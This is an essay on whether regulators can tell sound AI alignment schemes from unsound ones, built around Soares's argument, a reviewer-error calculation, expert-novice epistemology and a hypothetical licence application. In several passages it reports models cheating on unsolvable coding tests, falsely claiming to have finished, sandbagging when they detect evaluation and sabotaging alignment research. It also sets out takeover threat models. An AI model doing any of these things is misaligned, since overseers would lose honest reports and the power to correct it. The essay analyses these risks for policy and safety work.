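# Whether policymakers can tell good AI alignment schemes from bad ones, and whether regulating by type of research would be easier

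## What an official would have to judge

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The companies that build advanced AI all work on it, but none can yet guarantee the result. Governments are starting to write laws for the most capable systems. For a law to let safe projects proceed and stop unsafe ones, someone in government must be able to tell them apart.

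Some writers on AI risk doubt that governments have, or could find, an official who can tell good alignment schemes from bad ones. Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, argued that regulators could not separate real solutions from false ones while the field lacks a mature science. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. One response is to regulate by type of research, since an official may be able to see that a team is training a larger model without knowing whether the team's safety plan is good.

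### How training produces a model

The code that engineers write for a language model describes only the layout of a network and the procedure for training it. What the finished model does depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Engineers don't set these numbers by hand. In pre-training, the developer has the network make predictions about an enormous body of text and other data, such as what the next word will be, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, rewards some outputs and penalises others, and repeats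 this until the model performs as the developer wants on tests.

Neither stage of training writes an aim into the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that predicting the next word only partly coincides with giving accurate and helpful answers. An inspector who read all of a company's code would learn how the company trained the model but very little about what the training produced. The weights are also hard to interpret, because the network spreads the information behind any one behaviour over a great many of them. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared developing these models to gardening in Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025), saying that you can water and weed, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted by Axios in *Behind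 the Curtain* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

An alignment scheme is a proposed method for making a system aligned, together with the argument that the method will work. Researchers disagree about what "aligned" should cover, and *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three rival meanings. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computation. For example, the transformer, the network design behind most leading models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate cited in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

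Progress in capabilities is comparatively easy to see. A developer trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and tries again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment researchers lack this feedback loop. They want to know whether a powerful model, once in use, will do serious harm that nobody intended, but they cannot safely put it in a position to do that harm. They instead use indirect measures such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network, and somebody has to judge how much these reveal about how the powerful model will behave in use.

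### Four kinds of scheme

The most familiar scheme trains a model on judgements of its own output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The judgements can also be based on a written text. Anthropic aligns its Claude models to a document it calls a constitution. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the document began as fewer than 350 words of principles that researchers had picked ad hoc.

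*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) carried out the process on a small scale. It trained a model on synthetic documents that described a constitution's rules. It then generated questions to which a rule applied, collected answers from a model that was shown the constitution, and discarded the answers that broke the rules. It trained on the remaining answers with the constitution removed, so that the model would learn to follow the rules without seeing them. For the last 60 steps of training, a separate AI model checked each answer against the constitution, and its verdict supplied the reward.

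The scheme may appeal to a government because anyone can read the principles, which makes them easier to audit and revise (*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026). It fails if the model learns to satisfy the judge but misses the purpose of the rules. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes two ways this happens. A model may earn its reward in a way nobody intended, called reward hacking, or it may stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there. Großmann also cites an experiment in which stronger training on a stand-in measure first improved the real result and then made it worse. An official who sees only good answers to familiar questions cannot rule out any of these failures.

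Other researchers work on interpretability, which tries to read the network itself. They hope, among other things, to detect hidden goals, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists this among the problems that the field's simpler tools might help with soon. If that worked, an inspector would no longer have to rely on a model's good behaviour. Researchers have already worked out how models represent some concepts and carry out some simple tasks, but they are still far from being able to identify a model's goals. A tool could miss a harmful goal entirely, or detect it in the model its makers studied but miss it in the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly.

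A third approach hands part of the work to AI. In its modest form, AI systems help people check answers that are too long or difficult to check alone. For example, two systems might argue opposite sides before a human judge. In the ambitious form, AI does the alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues describe a process in which the present generation of AI agents works with people to gather evidence that the next generation is safe. The next generation then does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the research at each step. This is meant to let safety work keep pace with the systems it has to control.

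The chain can break because an early model sabotages the research or because nobody finds a solution, though in the second case everyone would at least know. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a case in which nobody cheats and the evidence looks excellent but contains errors that human reviewers miss. For example, ten papers might each find the next model safe but all depend on one assumption about how models work. A reader who counts them as ten independent results will be far too confident. The agents also don't always report their own work honestly. On coding tasks that had no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. People can still catch many such errors today, but they may miss them in research that is harder to check than code.

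The last kind of scheme would rest on a theory of how the system reasons. According to Soares, researchers might show real understanding by writing small programs by hand that do parts of what a trained network does, or by predicting its odd failures before anyone observes them. With such a theory, a team could work out what a model would do in a situation too dangerous to stage. The scheme would fail if the theory fitted every laboratory result but broke down in the one setting that mattered. Soares compares this to Newtonian mechanics, which correctly predicted a vast range of observations but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. No team has such a theory for current models, so an official who received this kind of scheme today would be judging a research plan.

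### Three questions that are easy to confuse

To judge whether a model is dangerous now, government staff can run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, they might test whether it can break into a computer network, or whether it deceives people when doing so would help it achieve a goal. The results are imperfect, since models sometimes underperform in tests and have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. But because the model already exists, staff can test it again.

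An official would have to judge whether a scheme will keep a stronger model safe before anyone has built that model. Researchers can try the scheme on weaker systems, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because their written reasoning states their intentions. But Bowkis and colleagues caution that a technique that works on those systems may not work on one more capable than people. Großmann cites a proof that, for sufficiently general systems, no procedure can always decide whether a system has a given alignment property across every possible input. A finite set of observations also cannot generally certify that property for an unlimited range of inputs. These worst-case results rule out a universal alignment test, though Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals can be met under restricted conditions.

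An inspector can often tell what kind of work a team is doing from its people, machines and records, without judging whether the project will succeed. For example, the inspector can check how much computation the team used and whether it trained a new model or examined an old one. Some cases are harder, because a study of a network's internals may also show how to make the network more capable.

In practice, people confuse the questions of whether a model is dangerous, whether an alignment scheme works, and what type of research a team does. For example, a minister might conclude that a company's alignment method works because its model passed every test for deception, when the tests only covered the current model. That model may be harmless even if the company's scheme is worthless, and a team that does only alignment research may need to study a dangerous model.

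### One application under two rules

Suppose a company, Larkfield, asks permission to train a successor to its current model. It plans to use 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit developers use to measure training computation. It will train the successor on a constitution, have copies of the current model carry out the alignment research, and search the new network for hidden goals. The application includes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence consists of forty experiments, all with favourable results.

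A merits review depends on whether the particular scheme would work. The regulator has to judge whether Larkfield's forty pieces of evidence should count as forty or as something closer to one, since copies of a single model produced them all. She also has to judge whether a tool that found goals researchers had planted in the old model would find goals that nobody planted in the new one. If she is satisfied, Larkfield gets its licence, while a rival with the same chips and a weaker argument does not.

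A category rule permits, restricts or bans an activity by its type, regardless of the quality of the individual project. MIRI's draft treaty contains several such rules. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision, with inspectors checking that the supervised runs use only approved methods. Larkfield's run is a hundred times the limit, so the regulator refuses it without opening the safety case. If the company had asked only to examine its existing model, and the rule did not restrict such work, she would have let it go ahead even if she thought the research hopeless.

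A regulator who reviews schemes on their merits may approve a persuasive one that does not work, while one who applies a category rule may block a scheme that would have worked, or allow a small project that is dangerous in a way the rule's drafters did not foresee. A category rule also still requires judgements about merit. Somebody must choose the approved methods, and the conditions that MIRI's researchers suggest for lifting their restrictions include an established consensus that alignment methods for superhuman AI are effective. Their proposal postpones the hard judgement until there is more science to base it on. The delay could be very valuable, but someone will still have to decide whether the methods work.

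### Who in government needs to know what

Legislators choose the kind of rule and would never see Larkfield's application, so they need to know only what mistakes each kind of rule produces and whether anyone could carry it out. The regulator who conducts a merits review must understand enough of the science to weigh contested evidence, or have a sound way of deciding whose reading of it to trust.

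Inspectors enforcing a category rule mostly need to understand chips, data centres and records. The methods in the draft treaty include tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and rerunning a company's declared computations to check that it reported them accurately. Inspectors need more specialised knowledge to check that a team has used no unapproved training method, but they still don't have to judge whether its alignment scheme works.

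Government testers are the nearest thing most states have to their own experts. They work at bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, known as CAISI until autumn 2026. They are skilled at finding the worst a model can do, which mainly helps to judge whether it is dangerous now. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, call the alignment of superhuman AI an unsolved problem. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, describes a bill before Congress under which private verifiers would assess the models and an attorney general could ask a court to block a release. The final decision might then fall to a judge with no technical training.

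Can policymakers judge whether a scheme will keep a stronger model safe? If not, is there a rule about types of research that they could enforce without making that judgement?

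## The argument that regulators cannot tell real solutions from false ones

In an October 2023 essay, Soares asked readers to imagine that governments had already halted progress in AI capabilities worldwide. Somebody would then have to decide which teams could resume and how far each could go. He expected officials to get this wrong even with all the time and legal power they needed.

The argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* has five premises:

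1. There is no mature science of AI minds. Researchers can train a model, but they have little idea what passes for motivation inside it.
2. Without that science, rival teams will offer assurances that don't fit together. Soares gives five examples. One team points out how rarely its AI says bad words. Another reports that, according to its evaluations, the AI can't deceive people yet. A third says its AI acts submissively, and that only someone who mistakes it for a human would expect this to change. A fourth plans to arrange many AIs in a large bureaucracy and have them solve alignment. A fifth has set up incentives so that if one AI betrays its makers, another will report it.
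3. The sound answers may not be among those on offer. For Soares, a sound answer would admit that nobody knows what is going on inside these systems, and that people must learn far more before continuing.
4. The people who want to race ahead have money, power and status.
5. An official who can't say which insight is missing will find it socially hard to keep telling everyone "no".

Soares thinks a licensing system might work in some circumstances, and he does not claim that officials are stupid. If several teams had shown that they understood today's models in detail, and had competing theories of how larger ones would behave, officials could follow the scientific consensus and license limited increases in capability to test the most promising theories. He calls this "a difficult but plausibly-solvable problem", though he isn't thrilled about trusting a bureaucracy with it.

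He does not expect such a consensus to form in time, partly because he thinks most alignment work also makes AI more capable. He concludes that the world should "stop entirely" and reach the benefits of advanced technology by another route, such as uploading (running a human mind on a computer). His fallback is to make AI a science again, provided something stops the new science from causing a catastrophe first.

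Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the subject in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where the chapter on how companies approach alignment is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, considers a single international institute that would do all advanced AI research under a worldwide ban on everyone else. They reject the idea because a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. The institute's leaders would also have to turn down thousands of proposals, probably over decades, and Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that they would keep doing so. The leaders might think that approving research is part of their job, or want more of the medical advances that the researchers keep producing.

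The later version relies more heavily on the claim that every available scheme is unsound. If that is true, an official needs to be able to refuse them all, and her skill at comparing them hardly matters.

### How a good reviewer can approve mostly bad schemes

Soares gives no numbers, but an example shows why the number of sound schemes matters. Suppose 20 teams each submit a scheme, only one scheme would work, and a reviewer is right 80% of the time about both sound and unsound schemes. On average, she approves 0.8 sound schemes and 3.8 unsound ones (20% of 19), so about 83% of her approvals go to unsound schemes. There are so many unsound schemes that her mistaken approvals outnumber her correct ones, even though she judges most schemes correctly.

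In general, let *p* be the share of schemes that are sound, *s* the chance that she approves a sound scheme, and *f* the chance that she approves an unsound one. The unsound share of her approvals is then

(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*].

In the example, *p* is 0.05, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2. Suppose she improves to rejecting 99% of unsound schemes and still approves 80% of sound ones. She then approves 0.19 unsound schemes on average, and the unsound share of her approvals falls to about 19%. To bring that share down to 5%, she would have to reject 99.8% of unsound schemes.

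If the pool contains no sound scheme, every approval is a mistake, however good she is. At 80% accuracy she approves four of the 20 on average and almost certainly approves at least one. At 99% accuracy she still has an 18% chance of approving at least one. With a thousand unsound proposals, which is fewer than Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, a reviewer who errs once in a thousand times has a 63% chance of approving at least one. These chances assume that her mistakes are independent. If several teams rely on the same false assumption and she shares it, she will tend to approve all their proposals.

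The one-in-20 figure is only an illustration. If ten of the 20 schemes were sound, the reviewer with 80% accuracy would approve eight sound ones and two unsound ones. So someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy could accept everything Soares believes about officials and still let them choose between schemes.

The harm a mistake would do also matters. In the first example the reviewer approves 4.75 unsound schemes for every sound one, so her approvals do more good than harm only if a sound scheme does more than 4.75 times as much good as an unsound one does harm. A government might accept that ratio for research grants, where a bad choice wastes some money, but it could hardly do so if one unsound scheme might kill everyone.

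### How well the premises hold up

Few alignment researchers would call their field a mature science. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment may still prove as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that researchers have seen little evidence to rule this out. He is more hopeful than Soares, since he doubts that alignment is as difficult as the hardest open problems in mathematics.

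People disagree more about what kind of science an official would need. One commenter on Soares's essay objected that people might be able to predict how a system will behave in new conditions without understanding every algorithm inside it. An engineer can predict the pressure in a boiler without tracking each molecule of steam. Nobody has a theory like that for AI yet, but if one existed, officials could rely on it long before anyone had worked out all the algorithms inside a network. Another commenter, defending Soares, compared machine learning to ancient medicine and cookery, in which people had useful rules of thumb but could not explain why they worked.

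The premise about rival assurances is weaker than it looks, because Soares's five examples are compatible and a single company could offer all of them at once. The claims about bad words, deception and submissiveness describe only the current model. An official could ask why they should hold for its successor without having a theory of AI minds, and so could set these claims aside. She would need real expertise to judge the other two, the AI bureaucracy and the AI informers, which are plans for controlling later systems.

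The premise that no sound scheme is available is the hardest to test, because nobody can count the sound schemes. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and says Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They founded an AI company and stand to lose from a ban, but they are right that an analogy with alchemy can't show that every current scheme will fail.

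However hard or easy alignment is, a regulator will also rarely read the answer Soares favours in a licence application, because a company that wants a licence is unlikely to admit that it has no idea what is going on inside its model. She can hear that answer from people who aren't applying. MIRI's Malo Bourgon gave a version of it to Canadian legislators, in proceedings published on openparliament.ca. He asked them to build the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict frontier AI severely, should the political will arise. His request is milder than Soares's conclusion, since a government can build that capability without having decided to use it.

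Money and status could plausibly influence regulators. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* gives an invented example as part of an argument against AI regulation in general. A regulator refuses a small team's request for computing power to run a harmless interpretability experiment but approves huge training runs by large AI companies and defence contractors, probably because it sees these firms as national assets and because the rules were written with their requests in mind. The example points to a difficulty for Soares, because the companies that could sway a licensing office would lobby just as hard against a ban.

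Yudkowsky and Soares use two disasters to support the claim that officials can't keep refusing. In their telling, the operators at Chernobyl had already aborted their safety test three times and would have been embarrassed to do so again, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession. "Between Chernobyl and the Challenger, three delays seems to be the human limit," they write in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*. They admit they are less confident about institutions than about machine intelligence, and the examples are weak. Both concern people running a project, not an outside regulator. Yudkowsky and Soares also picked two cases that ended in disaster, and few people write about the cases in which an official refuses for years and nothing happens.

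Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, became famous for refusing to approve the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s. She held out for more than a year, despite repeated pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. When she began, doctors had not yet discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, but she could see that the company's safety evidence was inadequate, and the law allowed her to wait for better evidence. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if the law required companies to prove their case and let the regulator refuse approval when they failed. The regulator would still have to recognise inadequate evidence, and do so far more often than Kelsey did.

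In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. He expects them to hold back an AI while a legible problem is visibly unsolved, but thinks they are much more likely to go ahead if the remaining problems are obscure. A researcher who solves a legible problem may therefore remove the only reason officials had for waiting, while the obscure problems remain. Dai thinks that making an obscure problem understandable to officials is almost as good as solving it.

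A commenter doubted that officials would hold back even then. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", a failure anyone could understand. One contract doesn't show how governments behave in general, but it suggests that officials may approve a flawed system because they want it, and a better grasp of the science would not prevent that.

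### Medicines and aeroplanes

Governments often approve things that nobody fully understands. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed explanation of how they work. A drug regulator doesn't need such an explanation, because a clinical trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. If the benefits outweigh the harms, she can approve it. An AI regulator might be able to judge alignment schemes by their results in the same way.

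Trials can replace theory only if the participants resemble the people who will later take the drug, and if a harmful drug injures few enough participants that everyone else can learn from the result. The test subject must also not change its behavior because it detects the trial, which a drug can't do but an AI model might. None of these conditions is assured for an alignment scheme, which developers can safely try only on weaker models.

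People who favour a ban also use the comparison with medicine. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, points out that companies must satisfy independent experts before they sell a new drug. According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, he would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can control it and the public strongly supports building it. Soares would trust officials under a similar condition.

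Engineers have also built many things before scientists could explain them. In the comments on Soares's essay, one reader used the Wright brothers to argue that people learn to control a technology by making it more capable. The commenter said the brothers spent their time improving gliders, gathered their own aerodynamic data after finding that much of the published data was wrong, and solved control quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. This was a reply to some accounts that say the brothers worked out how to steer before they added an engine, and conclude that alignment should come before capabilities. On the commenter's view, banning work on better aircraft until steering was solved would have prevented the solution.

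A defender of Soares replied that researchers understand language models far less well than the Wrights understood flight. He compared the models to the human brain, saying that people can invent a useful device that connects to the brain without learning how the brain works. Another reader added that AI developers can get much further without detailed understanding than the Wrights could, because they can keep adding data and computation and the model improves even if no one knows why.

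The history of flight shows that building can produce understanding, but it is less useful to an official who has to approve a design in advance. An official asked in 1900 to choose the best flying machine from 20 sets of drawings would probably have chosen badly. A few years later, she could have watched which one flew. A glider crash killed at most the pilot, and other people could study the wreck.

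### Whether the first attempt has to work

Soares responds to these comparisons by arguing that an alignment scheme must work on the first high-stakes attempt. He imagines a country considering making a man called Bob its dictator. To test him, the citizens first make him the pretend dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so the citizens learn little about what he will do when he commands an army. Similarly, an AI that behaves well while people can still correct it may behave differently once they can't.

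Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, examined the claim in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He places the first critical try when AI gains what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. People can survive a badly aligned system before then because it is too weak to defeat them, but afterwards their survival depends on how it behaves.

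Carlsmith points out that a try can be critical without being very dangerous. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water could die if it were poisoned, with no chance to learn from the mistake, but poisoning is so unlikely that people drink anyway. People have also succeeded at hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, by practising in settings that were similar enough but less dangerous. With AI, they could learn from catching a weaker system trying to seize power. So the argument about first attempts depends on a further claim, that experience with weaker systems teaches too little about stronger ones. The story of Bob gives one reason to believe it, and Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will actively work against attempts to discover their motives.

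Carlsmith suggests that people might avoid some critical tries. If governments and companies kept enough power and good enough defences, no single AI could take over even if it tried. He thinks this is plausible and worth working towards. It would be harder to prevent a group of AIs from being able to take over together. For example, a company might need one superhuman AI to defend its network against another, and the two might then cooperate. Many AIs could also seize power at about the same time without any agreement between them. He expects that, if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over by coordinating.

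While AI is too weak to take over, approving an unsound scheme may lead to a bad accident, but people can study the accident and withdraw the licence. Once AI is strong enough, a single unsound approval could lead to a takeover that people can't reverse. A regulator would want to become much stricter before that point, but Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when they have reached it.

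### Whether the argument proves too much

If officials should refuse any system that nobody can fully analyse, they would have to refuse much besides AI. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that anyone who distrusts machines smarter than people, because their inner workings are too complicated to check, should also distrust Soares's own alternatives, uploaded minds and people with greatly enhanced intelligence. Soares had called the dangers of uploading "more surmountable" but put off explaining why. An enhanced human would differ from an AI in starting with a human brain, and people have long experience of human motives, but those motives might not survive a large increase in intelligence.

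Yudkowsky and Soares have since answered part of the objection. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they say that they don't demand a mathematical proof of safety and that society should take justified risks. Even a proof about a computer program can fail if the physical machine differs from the model in the proof. In a rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected one, and the electrical disturbance alters the protected cell. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI development because they expect disaster by default, and they compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff.

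This answers the charge that they demand the impossible, but it also makes their argument depend more on whether disaster is the default outcome. If it is, the case for stopping hardly needs the claim that officials are bad judges. If it isn't, their bad judgement may only be a reason to give officials better evidence or to move more slowly.

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its AI 2027 scenario, proposed a slower route of this kind in its 2026 Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, so that each could take time over safety without fearing that the other would race ahead. Critics say that an elite would end up deciding which research to permit. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the plan's supporters reply that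 regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous lines of research and would have to base any ban on evidence that anyone could inspect.

Publicity would help with some of the weaknesses Soares describes. A powerful company would find it harder to win a favour in private, and outside researchers could point out errors the regulator had missed. A regulator may also find it easier to recognise a clearly dangerous method than to certify that another is safe. But if many researchers read the same evidence and still disagree, the regulator has to decide whom to believe.

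She faces the same difficulty if she takes Soares's advice to stop everything. She would not have to compare the 20 schemes, but she would have to believe his claim that none of them is good enough, and other experts will tell her that he is wrong.

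## Whether a non-expert can judge between experts

An official who has to choose between Soares and his critics may lack the expertise of alignment researchers, and the researchers themselves may not know the answer. A government can hire or consult experts to make up for its lack of expertise, but if the science itself is missing, those experts will go on disagreeing.

Larkfield's application could run into both obstacles. If other researchers have already shown that its tool for finding hidden goals misses a certain kind of goal, an official without training may not know this, but a specialist could tell her in an afternoon. But if the tool has passed every trial anyone has devised, no specialist can tell her whether it will work on a successor cleverer than the tool's users, because nobody has such a successor to try it on.

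Soares's case against regulators rests mainly on missing science. But when two experts contradict each other, an official who can't follow the argument may not be able to tell whether the evidence leaves the question unsettled or one expert is making a mistake that the rest of the field could point out.

### What a novice can go on

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice could have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other without first becoming an expert herself. She can look at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right.

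A non-expert can rarely check the arguments directly, because much of what an expert offers in support of a conclusion is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that people outside the field can't tell whether it is true. But a non-expert can still follow the exchange. If one expert rebuts all of a rival's evidence and the rival never rebuts his, the first expert probably knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too. Language models have made fluency an even poorer guide than it was when Goldman wrote in 2001, because anyone can now get a polished answer to any objection within seconds. An official may learn more from which objections a company keeps avoiding than from how fluently it answers the others.

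Counting experts works only if they have thought for themselves. Suppose expert X endorses an alignment scheme and expert Y then agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement should raise a novice's confidence only if

P(Y endorses | X endorses and the scheme works) > P(Y endorses | X endorses and the scheme fails).

A disciple who repeats whatever an expert says is as likely to agree when the expert is wrong as when he is right, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence for the expert's claim.

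Whether experts judge independently can make a large difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one scheme in 20 would work, and that each expert endorses 80% of sound schemes and 20% of unsound ones. One endorsement raises the chance that a scheme works from 5% to about 17%. If the experts make their mistakes independently, a second endorsement raises it to about 46% and a third to about 77%. If the later experts simply follow the first, it stays at about 17%, however many of them there are.

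In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that an expert's followers can sometimes add evidence. For example, if people follow an expert because he was right before, the size of his following is some evidence about him. An official would need to know why they follow him. Soares and Yudkowsky are close colleagues and co-authors, so the official should count them as little more than one witness. The same goes for ten employees of one AI company who all endorse its safety plan.

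Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman points out that a degree or licence shows that established members of a field found the holder's methods and beliefs acceptable. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can train a model, but weaker evidence that they can judge whether a much stronger model would stay safe. Credentials also don't help a non-expert choose between leading researchers who disagree. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Bengio takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, while LeCun has called it "ridiculously overblown", as Jha and colleagues note.

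An official can often find out about an expert's interests without technical knowledge. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap is large enough to justify caution, though it doesn't prove that money distorted the research, since companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs.

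In AI, nearly everyone who understands the systems has something at stake. Researchers at AI companies may own shares in them, and a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban would have trouble raising money if its donors stopped worrying. Goldman also warns that a whole field may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders in order to win funding. A novice would find that harder to detect than one expert's conflict of interest, because the other experts she might ask would share the bias.

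Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2001, ordinary people had no way to tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude that he knows something she doesn't, even if she never learns how he makes them. She can then trust his students somewhat more and ask him which of his colleagues are good.

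Alignment researchers could build similar track records by predicting how the next model will behave before its developer releases it. Writers who fear an AI takeover warned for years that models might learn to recognise when people are testing them, and models have become better at this, which counts in these writers' favour. But their most important predictions concern systems that nobody has built, and by the time officials could see whether those predictions were right, it would be too late to act on them.

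A record can also measure the wrong thing. Skene (2018), in *Up to the courts*, quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert for his method's error rate. The expert said it was zero, because the defendant had been convicted in every case where he testified. His record showed only that juries believed him. A company would make a similar mistake by pointing out that none of its models had ever tried to seize power if they were all too weak to try.

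Goldman concludes that novices often face a daunting task but aren't always helpless. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that a novice has little chance of settling the experts' question for herself, but argues that philosophers should stop looking for a way for novices to choose between experts. A private person can follow that advice by keeping an open mind, but a regulator can't because she has to grant or withhold the licence.

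### Fields in which only experts can recognise experts

Novices can judge experts much more easily in some fields than in others. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if an ordinary adult can judge its results. For example, a mechanic's customer can tell whether the car starts. A "subtle" field has no such test. Nguyen admits that he could not distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

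Novices who can't judge the experts in one field can still trust them if another field, whose success is easy to see, depends on their work. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. Nguyen calls a hard-to-judge field a "cognitive island" if no easily judged field depends on it. People can recognise an expert on an island only if they have some expertise themselves. He thinks morality and art criticism may be islands. He also describes "cognitive swamps", which have some connection to easily judged fields but are so hard to check that they work much like islands for a while. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash.

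Non-experts seem poorly placed to judge between experts on alignment. Anyone can see whether a present chatbot follows instructions or insults its users, but work on aligning models more capable than people has no such obvious results yet. A company can sell a polite chatbot for years while relying on a false theory of how to align its successors, whereas nuclear engineers would soon find out if the physics they use were badly wrong. An official may still be tempted to trust a company's work on future models because its present ones behave well, since the same companies, and often the same researchers, do both.

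Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even in fields where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. Few people who need advice know nothing at all, and someone who knows a little can recognise someone who knows more. In one of his examples, an adviser keeps producing arguments that his student had not thought of and, on reflection, usually finds better than his own. The student then has good reason to think the adviser is the greater expert, even though they disagreed at first. A government could similarly hire a few people with some knowledge of alignment and rely on them to find others who know more.

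The method can also fail even when everyone is diligent and honest. People with mistaken beliefs tend to choose advisers who share them, and then grow more confident when those advisers agree with them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. A minister who already thinks alignment is mostly a matter of good engineering will probably be more impressed by engineers who say so, just as one who has just read Yudkowsky and Soares will probably be more impressed by their allies.

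Even a minister who chose the right experts would have trouble persuading anyone else that she had. On an island, people with different views pick different experts, so no credential is accepted by everyone. Nguyen compares this to libertarians and progressives, who may agree on who counts as an economist but not on which economists to trust. A licensing office has to defend its decisions to companies, courts and the next government, and each of them can find qualified people who would have decided otherwise.

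### How well judges assess scientific evidence

Since the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, American trial judges have had to decide whether expert scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The court suggested that they consider whether a test could prove the theory false, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed the work, and whether the field generally accepts it. When the case returned to a lower court, a judge complained that he and his colleagues were "largely untrained in science" but had to settle disputes among respected scientists "in areas where there is no scientific consensus". *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, which quotes him, calls this the fundamental paradox of expert evidence, because the people with the power to decide know less than the witnesses they are judging.

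Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, interviewed a random sample of 400 state court judges by telephone, chosen to represent the country. They asked the judges what the court's criteria meant and how they would apply them. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. The judges gave the most weight to general acceptance, which is understandable, since a judge can find out whether a field accepts a method without understanding the method. General acceptance wouldn't help an alignment regulator much, because the field has no generally accepted method for aligning superhuman AI.

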